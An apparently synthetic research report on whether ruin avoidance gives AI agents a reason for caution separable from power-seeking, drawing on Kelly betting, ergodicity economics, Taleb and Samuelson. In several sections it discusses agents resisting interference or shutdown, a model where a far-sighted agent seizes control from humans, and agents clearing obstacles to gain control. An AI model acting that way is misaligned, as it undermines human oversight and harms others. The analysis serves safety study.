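# Ruin avoidance as a ground for caution in AI agents that do not seek power

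## Ruin, compounding returns and power

Ruin means entering a state from which the agent, or whoever bears the loss, cannot recover. A gambler who has lost the whole stake has nothing left to bet, and a trading firm that has lost its capital cannot profit from the next good year. People who manage such risks usually accept a lower expected gain to avoid ruin. An AI agent, meaning a program or machine that chooses actions to pursue an objective, can also be ruined. A robot can break permanently, a trading program can exhaust its account, and a software agent can lose the access its task depends on.

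Ruin avoidance interests people who work on AI safety because it seems to provide a ground for caution that does not depend on the agent having good values. An agent with one life or one bankroll has reason to be careful whatever it is trying to do. But many researchers expect capable agents to gather resources and control for a similar reason, since these help with almost any goal, as does staying in existence. A cash reserve, for example, guards against bankruptcy but is also a form of power. The question is whether an agent can have the caution without also having reasons to gain resources or control, a property this report calls separability. Stating that question precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning and economics.

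### Agents, horizons and absorbing states

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and reinforcement learning is a way of finding good policies by trial and error.

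"Good" normally means a high expected return. The return is the sum of rewards along one run, and the expected return is the probability-weighted average over all possible runs. An agent that cares only about this average is risk-neutral. The sum can end at a fixed final step, or it can run forever with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted and one with γ near 1 is far-sighted. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard measure, an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead.

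An absorbing state is one that an agent can never leave. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh distinguish it from a terminating state, which ends the episode. The distinction matters because when an episode of a game ends, the environment resets to a starting position, and a loss in one game does not affect the next. Ruin happens when there is no reset. Training often has resets, but real use often doesn't. For this reason, Baumann criticises the standard objective in *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning*, because it favours policies that do well on average over thousands of fresh starts, while the person using the agent usually cares about one run.

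### The delivery robot

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the complaint with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, so a successful trip is worth 90 points, but it passes through a crowd where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route avoids the crowd and takes 20 steps, for 80 points. The direct route has the higher average, at about 89 points per trip. Yet a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and after that it earns nothing.

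It is tempting to conclude that expected value is the wrong thing to maximise. The example doesn't quite support that. What goes wrong is taking the expectation one trip at a time. Suppose that the robot plans N trips, that it always uses the same route, and that a trip on which it perishes pays nothing. The expected total for the direct route is then 90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^N), which simplifies to 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N). The safe route gives 80 × N. Working these out for a few horizons gives:

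| Trips planned | Direct route, expected points | Safe route, points | Chance that the robot survives the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 90% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 50 | 3,519 | 4,000 | 61% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |

For 23 or more trips, plain expected-value maximisation favours the safe route. The expected total from the direct route never exceeds 8,910 points, however many trips are planned, because the robot completes an average of 99 deliveries before someone destroys it.

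Comparing the routes by number of trips slightly favors the safe route, because each safe trip takes twice as long. Over equal time, N direct trips compare with N/2 safe ones, and the safe route doesn't score higher until about 190 direct trips (7,590 points against 7,600 for 95 safe trips). By then, 1,900 time steps in, the robot on the direct route has only a 15% chance of still running. The safe route is still better in the long run, but the robot has to look much further ahead to prefer it.

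A planner that can switch routes does better than either fixed policy. Going direct gains 9.1 expected points on the current trip but reduces expected future earnings by 1%, so the safe route is better whenever those earnings exceed 910 points. This is the case while 12 or more trips remain, so the optimal robot takes the safe route until it has 11 trips left and then goes through the crowd every time. Discounting gives a similar result. If γ applies per trip, the safe route is better when γ is above roughly 0.92, which corresponds to an effective horizon of a little over 12 trips.

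So an absorbing state gives even a risk-neutral agent a reason for care, provided it looks far enough ahead. The calculation includes no separate penalty for destruction. The robot has a reason to avoid destruction only because it would lose its future deliveries, so that reason is weaker when those deliveries are worth less.

### Two averages, and the word "ergodic"

Baumann and colleagues describe the robot's predicament with a pair of averages. The ensemble average is the average over many parallel runs at one time, which is the expected value. The time average is the average along one run as it grows long. A reward process is ergodic when the two agree:

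$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}$$

Here $r_t^{(j)}$ is the reward at step t of run j. The left side averages over a huge fleet of robots at one time step, and the right side averages over a single robot's endless run. The equality must hold for every time step t and, with probability one, for every run i. The safe route meets this condition because both sides equal 80 points per trip. The direct route's returns are non-ergodic because the fleet averages about 89 points on the first trip, while any single robot has a time average of zero, since it breaks after finitely many deliveries and earns nothing more.

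Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker property, asymptotic ergodicity, which requires only that the two averages agree in the long run. By their theorem, the always-direct robot has this property, because almost the whole fleet is eventually gone and the ensemble average also falls to zero. They list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, which is right under the strict definition. Given enough time, though, the loss of robots also lowers the ensemble average, which explains why a long enough horizon was sufficient to make the robot careful.

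Returns are multiplicative, or compounding, when gains and losses are proportional to what the agent already holds. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, contrast this with additive repetition, under which a millionaire and a pauper would have the same chance of gaining $10,000. Under multiplicative repetition, they would have the same chance of gaining 1% of their wealth. Baumann applies the idea to machines by treating wealth as the state, a bet as the action and each gain or loss as the reward.

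Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin that adds 11% to its wealth on heads and removes 10% on tails. The expected gain is 0.5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.11 × 0.90 = 0.999, so wealth slowly shrinks in a run with equal numbers of each. After 1,000 tosses, a starting sum of $100 has an expected value of about $14,700 but a median of about $61. The average is so much higher because of a tiny share of extremely lucky runs, and that share shrinks as the tosses continue.

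A longer horizon makes the game more attractive to a risk-neutral agent, but it also makes any given run more certain to decline. Wealth never reaches exactly zero, so the ruin is gradual. Peters and Gell-Mann instead evaluate the gamble by its growth rate over time, which for compounding wealth is the average change in the logarithm of wealth. Staking the fraction of wealth that maximises this average is called growth-optimal, or Kelly, betting. They grant that the plain expected value can still matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, but a lone agent has no such group to draw on.

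"Ergodic" also describes a property of Markov chains, and a decision process becomes a Markov chain once its policy is fixed. A chain is ergodic if every state is reachable from every other and the chain does not get trapped in a cycle. This definition concerns states and does not directly involve rewards, but Baumann and colleagues prove that an ergodic chain produces ergodic rewards if its starting state comes from the chain's long-run distribution. A paper that begins by assuming an ergodic chain has therefore ruled out ruin, because an absorbing state cannot lead to any other state.

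### Concave utility

Caution can also come from how an agent values outcomes. In economics, a utility function assigns a number to each level of wealth, and the agent maximises expected utility, whereas a risk-neutral agent maximises expected wealth. If the function is concave, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The agent is then risk-averse, meaning it will accept a guaranteed amount somewhat below a gamble's expected value to avoid the gamble.

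Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues for training AI systems to value resources in this way, gives the example of an agent choosing between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble, which is worth $50 on average, while a sufficiently risk-averse one takes the $40. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the same example and adds that if the sure offer were only $5, one might well want the agent to gamble. The degree of risk aversion therefore matters, and two standard formulas specify it in quite different ways.

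An agent with logarithmic utility values wealth w at ln(w). When it chooses between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100, it compares ln(w + 40) with the average of ln(w) and ln(w + 100). It is indifferent if it already owns exactly $80. It takes the sure $40 if it owns less, such as $20, and gambles if it owns more, such as $1,000, so it becomes more willing to take a given gamble as it grows richer.

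Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) removes that dependence. Its formula is 1 − exp(−αw), where a larger α means more aversion. With α = 0.01, a setting that *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses, and counting only the new money, the sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble 0.316. The agent takes the $40 because the gamble is worth the same to it as a sure $38, the gamble's certainty equivalent. Existing wealth would multiply the exponential term by the same factor for both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. CARA utility is also bounded above, so a 50% chance of winning a prize, however large, is never worth more than about $69 to this agent.

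The two formulas differ at zero wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a logarithmic agent will not accept any chance of losing everything, whatever the prize. A CARA agent's utility at zero is finite, so it will sometimes take that chance. For example, a CARA agent with $10 and α = 0.01 would accept a fair coin toss that either takes the $10 or adds $20, because the expected change in utility is positive. Risk aversion and ruin aversion are therefore different dispositions, and showing that an agent has one does not show that it has the other.

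### Power, and three ways to separate it from caution

Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of money, which confers power, and physical restraint, which removes it. The paper formalizes power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

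Under this broad definition, the robot has less power in the absorbing state than on the road, on almost any way of averaging over goals, because in the absorbing state it can do nothing. Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as comparative, and in their words "live and keep some options open" seeks more power than dying does. By that standard, the robot seeks power merely by walking around the crowd. If power-seeking meant only this, separability would fail by definition.

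People's worries are more specific, so it helps to distinguish three things an agent might do to avoid ruin. It might hold a reserve, such as a spare battery or some unspent money. It might resist interference, for instance by making itself hard to switch off. Or it might control others, which for the robot would mean clearing the crowd off the street. A reserve can be harmless to everyone else, but control over others is by its nature not harmless, and resisting interference is alarming mainly when the people interfering have good reason to. These categories overlap in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats seeking power for oneself and disempowering others as distinct aims, but points out that in some circumstances an agent pursuing the first will to some extent pursue the second.

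None of this requires an agent to value control for its own sake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek and earned points only for hiding or finding each other. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers because controlling the blocks helped them earn points.

The robot example can show how strong the motive to seek control might be. Suppose the robot could clear the crowd without losing any points, making the direct route perfectly safe and worth 90 points on every trip, or 17,100 points over 190 trips. If the direct route were the only one available, its expected total with the crowd in place would be 7,590, so clearing the crowd would gain about 9,500 points. With the safe route available, the robot can already get 15,200, so clearing the crowd gains at most 1,900. The safe route, which gives up only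 10 points per trip, therefore removes about four-fifths of the motive to clear the crowd but leaves the rest.

Far-sightedness made the robot careful, but it also strengthens this motive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that humans may shut down and that has no built-in aversion to gaining power at their expense. In that model, the agent has an incentive to seize control from the humans only if its discount factor is above a threshold. Making agents short-sighted could remove that incentive, but it could also make them less careful, like the short-sighted robot that goes through the crowd.

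Whether caution and power-seeking are separable can then mean three different things.

Logical separability requires only that someone could write down an objective that gives an agent reason to avoid ruin and no reason to gain resources or control. This is easy to do. For example, the objective could reward deliveries and survival while penalising every point of control beyond what the current task needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* allows for a similar agent, one averse to power-seeking itself, which would not seize power even where doing so served its other goals.

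Behavioural separability is more demanding. It holds if the best policy for the objective does not accumulate resources or control in realistic environments. An objective may never mention resources and still have a best policy that accumulates them, as with the hiders and their blocks. The original robot passes only because its world contains two routes and nothing to accumulate. If that world also had a shop selling batteries, the robot's best policy might be to stockpile them.

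Practical separability is the question of whether developers can train a system to be cautious without also training it to accumulate resources. Writing down a utility function does not show what a trained system will do. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tests systems on choices where one option, labelled "cooperate", is best for an agent with CARA utility and α = 0.01, while options labelled "rebel" or "steal" suit an agent that is risk-neutral or too risk-averse. The results are evidence of a system's attitude to gambles. A different test is needed to show how the same system behaves over a long task where it can build up a reserve and has a reason to want one.

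## The argument from long-run growth

The strongest case that time alone makes caution rational comes from a paper about communication channels, *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown how fast a noisy channel can carry information if the sender encodes messages well. Kelly found that this rate also has a meaning in gambling, even when nobody encodes the messages.

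Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before betting closes. The teams are equally good, so every bet pays even money. If the wire never makes an error, the gambler should stake everything on each bet and will double his money every time. If it sometimes makes errors, he has to decide how much of his capital to risk on each tip.

Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time. Staking everything maximises expected capital, which grows by 20% per bet, so $100 has an expected value of $619 after ten bets. But one wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance that all ten tips are right is 0.6%. If he continues indefinitely, he goes broke with probability one, and Kelly observed that the high average "would be little comfort".

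Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction ℓ of his capital each time. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + ℓ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − ℓ. If q is the chance that a tip is right and p the chance that it is wrong, the law of large numbers makes the share of wins settle at q, and his capital grows at the rate

$$G = q\log_2(1+\ell) + p\log_2(1-\ell)$$

with probability one. This rate is highest when ℓ = q − p. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, the gambler should stake 20% of his capital, which then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. The maximum of G is also exactly Shannon's rate for the channel, here about 0.03 bits per bet.

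Maximising G means maximising the expected logarithm of capital. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed a logarithmic utility function in 1738, arguing that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Kelly wrote that his own reason did not depend on how the gambler values money. Compounded gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. A gambler who values every dollar equally can therefore still have a reason to stake only 20%.

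Kelly also described a case where this reason disappears. Suppose the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected value, and in the long run he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. Losing a dollar doesn't shrink his later bets, because next week's dollar arrives anyway. So the caution depends on reinvestment, and also on the game having no fixed end. Kelly conceded that if betting stopped after a set number of rounds, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke.

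### Breiman's theorems and the meaning of "almost surely"

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who divide their money in a fixed way, and he left open whether a more flexible bettor could do better. Thorp's *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1975) credits Breiman with extending the results to a much more general setting. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) allowed the rival bettor to change stakes at any time, using all past results. Breiman assumed that the same game repeats independently, that it has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities and payoffs, and that money is infinitely divisible.

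Under those assumptions, Breiman proved that no rival does better in the long run than the Kelly bettor, who maximises expected log wealth. If a rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up to infinity over the rounds, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's goes to infinity with probability one. The theorem leaves out rivals who risk total loss, but they don't do better in the long run either. If a rival deviates for a while and then copies the Kelly bettor, the ratio stays finite, and the rival might even remain ahead if the early bets were lucky.

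Two more of Breiman's results concern reaching a target fortune. As the target grows, the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach it becomes at least as short as anyone else's, apart from a technical exception. With a fixed number of tosses of a favourable coin, another strategy may have a better chance than Kelly betting of reaching a given sum, but its advantage approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

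"Almost surely ahead in the long run" means that, with probability one, there is some round after which the Kelly bettor leads forever. That round need not come soon, and it may be impossible to name in advance. On the same 60% wire, a rival who stakes 40% each time, twice the Kelly fraction, is ahead of the Kelly bettor with probability 38% after 10 bets, 13% after 100 bets, and 0.04% after 1,000 bets.

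A rival whose stake is closer to the Kelly stake takes much longer to beat. Against someone who stakes 15%, the Kelly bettor needs roughly 4,200 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead, which is about 80 years at one bet a week. The theorem still holds, but it does little to help an agent that will make only a few hundred bets choose between 15% and 20%. It is more useful as a reason to avoid much larger stakes.

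Breiman also proved that the ratio of any strategy's wealth to the Kelly bettor's can never have an expected value above 1. For the rival who bets 40%, each win multiplies this ratio by 1.4/1.2, or 7/6, and each loss multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 3/4. The expected multiplier is 0.6 × 7/6 + 0.4 × 3/4, which is exactly 1. But the rival's expected wealth in dollars grows by 8% per bet, against 4% for the Kelly bettor, so someone who cares only about expected dollars can accept Breiman's result and still bet more.

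### A favourable coin toss that impoverishes most players

Peters and Gell-Mann use a coin toss that makes the same point without any risk of instant bankruptcy. A fair coin adds 50% to the stake on heads and removes 40% on tails. A player who stakes everything therefore multiplies wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, and expected wealth grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1.5+0.6}{2} = 1.05$$

or 5% per toss. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per toss is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5% per toss.

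Now let the player stake a fraction f and keep the rest aside. One head and one tail multiply wealth by

$$(1+0.5f)(1-0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f - 0.2f^2$$

This is largest when 0.1 = 0.4f, so the growth-optimal stake is one quarter of wealth. Two tosses then multiply wealth by 1.0125, or about 0.6% growth per toss. At a stake of one half, the product is 1 and wealth neither grows nor shrinks. Breiman credits Dubins and Savage with noticing that favourable games have such a critical fraction, above which a bettor's fortune shrinks towards zero even though every bet has a positive expected value.

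The table starts each player with $100.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected change per toss | Typical change per toss | Expected wealth after 100 tosses | Median wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.5% | +0.4% | $165 | $149 |
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0% | $1,181 | $100 |
| 75% | +3.75% | −1.9% | $3,970 | $15 |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 |

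The expected value keeps rising with the stake, while the median peaks at a stake of one quarter. Of the players who stake everything, about 14% are ahead after 100 tosses, and only about 1% have at least the average amount. After 1,000 tosses, roughly one in 7,000 is ahead. A few very lucky players again account for most of the average, as *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains.

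Typical growth is roughly the expected growth minus half the variance of the return. Moderate stakes do better because doubling the stake doubles the expected growth but quadruples the variance. For the full stake, the approximation gives 5% − 10.1% = −5.1%, close to the true loss of 5.1%. For a quarter stake, it gives 1.25% − 0.63% = 0.62%, which is also about right. Fluctuations reduce typical growth because returns multiply, so they affect even a player who doesn't mind them.

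The relevant average depends on the order in which one takes two limits, as *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) points out for a similar gamble. If the number of tosses is fixed at 100, the players' average wealth approaches $13,150 as more players are added. If the number of players is fixed instead, every player's wealth, and therefore the group's average, shrinks towards zero as more tosses are added. Peters and Gell-Mann note that a group must grow exponentially with time for its members to obtain the ensemble average by sharing. A fleet of a thousand identical agents that pool their winnings can therefore bet more boldly than one agent, but only for a limited time.

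### Zero and nearly zero

A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the bettor never stakes everything unless a win is certain. Peters and Gell-Mann call this a no-bankruptcy condition. They apply it to lotteries, where a player with logarithmic utility will never pay as much as their current wealth plus the smallest payout, however large the top prize.

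However, the Kelly rule only forbids risking all of one's wealth. Suppose an even-money bet wins 99.9% of the time. The Kelly stake is 0.999 − 0.001, or 99.8% of wealth. A bettor with $1,000,000 keeps back $2,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the rest. About nine wins would restore the million, so the loss is not a disaster in the mathematics, but it might well be one for a firm with salaries to pay.

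The theory also assumes that bets can shrink as wealth shrinks. Suppose the minimum stake is $1 and each $1 bet has a 60% chance of winning $1 and a 40% chance of losing $1. A bettor with $4 should stake 80 cents but can't. If the bettor makes $1 bets anyway and never stops, the chance of eventually going broke is (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20%. A bettor who stops at the last dollar avoids going broke but can't recover.

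Bets of a fixed size like these are additive, and for additive bets Peters and Gell-Mann recommend maximising expected wealth. The $1 bet is good by that standard, since it gains 20 cents on average. But in their additive model, a player's wealth can fall below zero and recover. If nobody will lend to a bankrupt player, favourable additive bets can still end in ruin. Kelly's gambler with the weekly dollar avoids ruin only because he receives another dollar every week.

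When bets are fully divisible, the best fraction of the bankroll to bet for long-run growth is the same for a player with $10 and a player with $10 million, and neither needs a bigger bankroll to bet safely. A bigger bankroll does make a player safer when bets have a minimum size. Starting with $10 instead of $4 then cuts the chance of ruin from about 20% to under 2%. Avoiding ruin therefore gives an agent that faces a minimum bet a reason to want a reserve.

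### Ergodicity economics

Ole Peters and his collaborators have turned Kelly's reasoning into a general theory of choice, ergodicity economics. Peters's 2019 *Nature Physics* article, *The ergodicity problem in economics*, starts from a habit borrowed from physics, where researchers often treat the time average and the expected value as equal. A model can leave out time when the two are equal, but Peters and his collaborators object that economists also leave it out when the two differ, as with compounding wealth.

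The recommended procedure starts with the wealth dynamics, which is the theory's term for how wealth changes. The next step is to find a function v of wealth whose changes from one period to the next are ergodic. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call v the ergodicity transformation. The agent then maximises the average rate of change of v. For additive dynamics, v is wealth itself, and the agent behaves as if risk-neutral. For multiplicative dynamics, v is the logarithm of wealth, and the agent behaves like Kelly's gambler.

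Peters and Adamou extend this beyond the two standard cases. In their main model, v follows a random walk in continuous time with constant drift α and constant volatility β:

$$dv = \alpha\,dt + \beta\,dW$$

Here dW is a small random shock. If the random part of the change in wealth has size b(x) at wealth x, then the slope of v must be β/b(x). When these swings get larger as wealth grows, v flattens and the agent looks risk-averse. Square-root utility, for example, corresponds to swings that grow with the square root of wealth. Peters and Adamou prove that any utility function with a sufficiently smooth inverse is growth-optimal under some wealth dynamics. The reverse doesn't hold, because some dynamics have no such transformation.

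The slope of the CARA formula, 1 − exp(−αw), falls exponentially with wealth, so the formula is growth-optimal only if the random swings grow exponentially with wealth. With α at 0.01, the swings would double with every extra $69. Few real environments are like that, so someone who wants a CARA agent will generally need a reason other than long-run growth.

Growth-optimal behaviour can also be bold. Peters and Adamou work through dynamics under which swings in wealth shrink as wealth grows, so a rich agent tends to stay rich. The matching utility function curves upwards, and a poor agent does best by taking risks to become rich. Maximising long-run growth therefore calls for caution when losses compound or when some losses are final, but not in every case.

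Peters and Adamou treat this dependence on circumstances as the theory's main advantage. A standard utility function can take almost any shape, but this theory predicts an agent's attitude to risk from how its wealth changes, which an observer can often measure. If the same agent moves from additive to multiplicative bets, its apparent utility function should change. Economists have objected sharply, and *Economists’ Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) attributes the whole programme to elementary misunderstandings.

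### Taleb's argument about ruin

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, draws a stricter conclusion from the same contrast between groups and individuals. His essay *The Logic of Risk-Taking*, quoted in The Currency's *To reach your investing potential do these four things*, opens with a hundred people who each gamble a set amount at a casino. Counting the money they have left reveals the casino's edge, but it reveals much less about a single gambler who keeps returning, because that gambler stops for good after going bust. *Taleb’s Curious Views On Probability*, a critical review, quotes Taleb's conclusion that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses". The reviewer replies that the distinction is well known and that investors seldom confuse the two cases.

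*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the argument in full. Someone who keeps taking the same tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability one. With a risk of one in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of ruin passes 50% after about 7,000 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. Someone who finds the risk reasonable once will have the same reason to take it the next time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that one should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though the ruin were inevitable.

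Taleb and colleagues then argue that no benefit can compensate for ruin. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so ruin, which lasts forever, does infinite harm. Even a tiny probability of infinite harm outweighs any finite gain. Kelly's gambler weighs any loss that leaves him some money against the possible winnings, but a decision-maker who follows Taleb and colleagues removes the ruinous options before weighing the rest.

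The claim about repetition is sound if exposures never end and the risk doesn't shrink towards zero. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total chance of ruin stays below 2% however long the exposures continue. The claim about infinite harm is sound only if the future is unlimited and its value never fades. The delivery robot with 11 trips left had only a finite amount to lose, and crossing the crowd was its best choice. Treating ruin as infinitely harmful also makes it hard to choose between two options that both carry some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid that difficulty by treating some natural risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived them for billions of years.

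Taleb and colleagues reserve the rule for harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction or the collapse of the biosphere. Whether a person risks everything they own is, in their view, generally a matter of individual preference, even if they could never recover from the loss. An AI trading agent that might empty its own account therefore falls outside the rule, although their point about repeated risks still applies. The rule might cover an agent whose errors could spread through the financial system.

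### What the argument requires of an agent

None of these authors assumes an agent that fears destruction, enjoys safety or wants control. Kelly lists two essential requirements for his theory: the possibility of reinvesting profits and the ability to vary the amount staked. The long-run argument also requires many repetitions and an agent that faces them on a single path, without a large group to share its losses. Peters and Gell-Mann exclude a player who will die after one coin toss, because that player has no later round to protect. A software agent that does one job and carries nothing forward is in much the same position.

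An agent that meets the conditions has a reason to limit its stakes, whatever it plans to do with the proceeds. The best stake on the coin toss is a quarter of its wealth whether it is saving for a hospital or a private army.

The argument assumes that the agent wants more of whatever compounds. Peters and Adamou describe growth optimality as a preference for more wealth over less, in situations where time reduces uncertainty. An agent can hold that preference without wanting to control anyone. But wealth confers power, and Peters and Adamou expect growth-optimal agents to accumulate more wealth than others and eventually dominate their environment.

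## The argument that caution comes from preferences, not from time

Many economists accept the theorems of Kelly and Breiman but deny that the theorems determine how anyone should bet. On this view, an agent's caution comes from its utility function, and an agent whose utility is not logarithmic has no reason to bet like Kelly's gambler, however long the game lasts. The American economist Paul Samuelson defended this position from the 1960s onwards. He opens *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) by granting that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him if the game goes on long enough. But he bets to suit his own taste for risk, not to finish ahead of a rival.

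### Finishing ahead and being better off

A common family of utility functions makes the objection concrete. A single number, η, sets the degree of risk aversion:

$$u(w) = \frac{w^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}, \qquad u(w)=\ln w \ \text{ when } \eta = 1$$

An agent with η = 0 is risk-neutral, and one with η = 1 bets like Kelly's gambler. Economists call these preferences constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), because the agent's attitude to gaining or losing a given percentage of its wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy it is.

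Suppose three such agents use Kelly's wire, which is right 60% of the time. By its own utility, each does best to stake the fraction ℓ of its wealth that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\ell}{1-\ell} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

That stake is best whether one bet remains or 1,000. If each agent starts with $100, the results are as follows.

| η | Best stake | Median wealth after 100 bets | Chance of finishing below $100 |
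|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | $111 | 46% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 20% | $749 | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | $455 | 6% |

The boldest agent has less money than the Kelly bettor with probability 82% after 100 bets and 99.9% after 1,000. Its bets are still right by its own utility function. Over 100 bets, it values its own strategy as much as a sure $5,050 and the Kelly strategy as much as a sure $1,979. The ratio between those sums grows with every further bet, so a longer game gives this agent no reason to move towards the Kelly stake.

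The agent with η = 2 is also almost sure to fall behind the Kelly bettor eventually. If that were a reason for the agent to change its stake, it would be a reason to double it. The long-run argument therefore recommends caution only to agents that would otherwise bet more than the Kelly stake.

A short deadline makes the objection stronger. Suppose an agent has $100, needs $200 for a repair, and has time for three bets. Staking 20% of its money each time gives it $173 at best, which isn't enough. Staking everything on one bet gives it a 60% chance of being able to pay for the repair.

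### Long horizons and unlikely events

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, show why most expected-utility maximisers can't plan only for the typical share of correct tips, even though the share in a long game will almost certainly be close to 60%. As the horizon grows, unusual runs become exponentially rarer, but compounding makes their effect on wealth exponentially larger. For a CRRA agent, one particular share of good rounds comes to dominate expected utility, and unless η = 1, it is generally not the typical share.

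The agent with η = 0.5 stakes the same amount as a Kelly bettor would if the wire were right 69% of the time. Most of its expected utility comes from runs in which the wire does about that well, and the chance of such a run in 1,000 bets is below one in a billion. The agent with η = 2 bets as though the wire were right only 55% of the time, because it gives so much weight to unlucky runs.

Eden and colleagues also prove that a CRRA investor would not give up any fixed fraction of its long-run growth rate to learn the future frequency of good and bad years. The investor already plans for one frequency, so a forecast has no value to it when measured in growth rates. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should choose this way.

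A practical objection to the expected-utility view is that nobody can estimate a one-in-a-billion probability well, so an agent whose stake depends on such events is vulnerable to small errors in its model. A defender of the view can answer that the agent still knows what it values, and that ignoring unlikely outcomes also reflects a preference.

Robert Merton and Samuelson, in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* (1974), criticized a subtler shortcut, which is to choose bets using only the mean and variance of the logarithm of wealth, because that logarithm roughly follows a bell curve after many rounds. The approximation is poor in the tails, which can matter most. For the coin toss that adds 50% or removes 40%, it overstates expected wealth by about 42% after 100 tosses and by a factor of about 32 after 1,000. This error grows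 with more tosses even though the curve fits typical outcomes better.

### Does repetition make a bet acceptable?

*Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson, 1963) describes a bet that Samuelson offered some colleagues over lunch. They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague declined because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. He expected the law of averages to make a profit virtually certain.

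The 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is about one in 2,300. Ross (1999) reports that critics find it implausible for anyone to refuse such a series. Samuelson nevertheless proved that his colleague was inconsistent to accept the series if he maximised expected utility and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach.

The proof takes a few lines. Let W₀ be the agent's starting wealth and Wₖ its wealth after k bets. Since the agent would refuse the next bet at any wealth, taking it always lowers expected utility:

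$$\mathbb{E}[u(W_k)\mid W_{k-1}] < u(W_{k-1})$$

Averaging over the possible values of Wₖ₋₁ gives E[u(Wₖ)] < E[u(Wₖ₋₁)]. This holds for every bet in the series, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u(W_n)] < \mathbb{E}[u(W_{n-1})] < \dots < u(W_0)$$

The agent prefers not to start the series, however long it is. As Samuelson pointed out, a longer series makes an overall loss less likely but never impossible, and it also makes the worst possible loss larger.

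The condition about wealth is demanding, because the colleague would have to refuse the single bet at almost every level of wealth he could reach over 100 bets, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts the bet as soon as it owns more than $200. Every CRRA agent accepts it once rich enough, because the stakes become tiny relative to its wealth. Samuelson himself warned that a long series can be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad. The theorem applies fully to a CARA agent, whose attitude to a given bet never changes with wealth.

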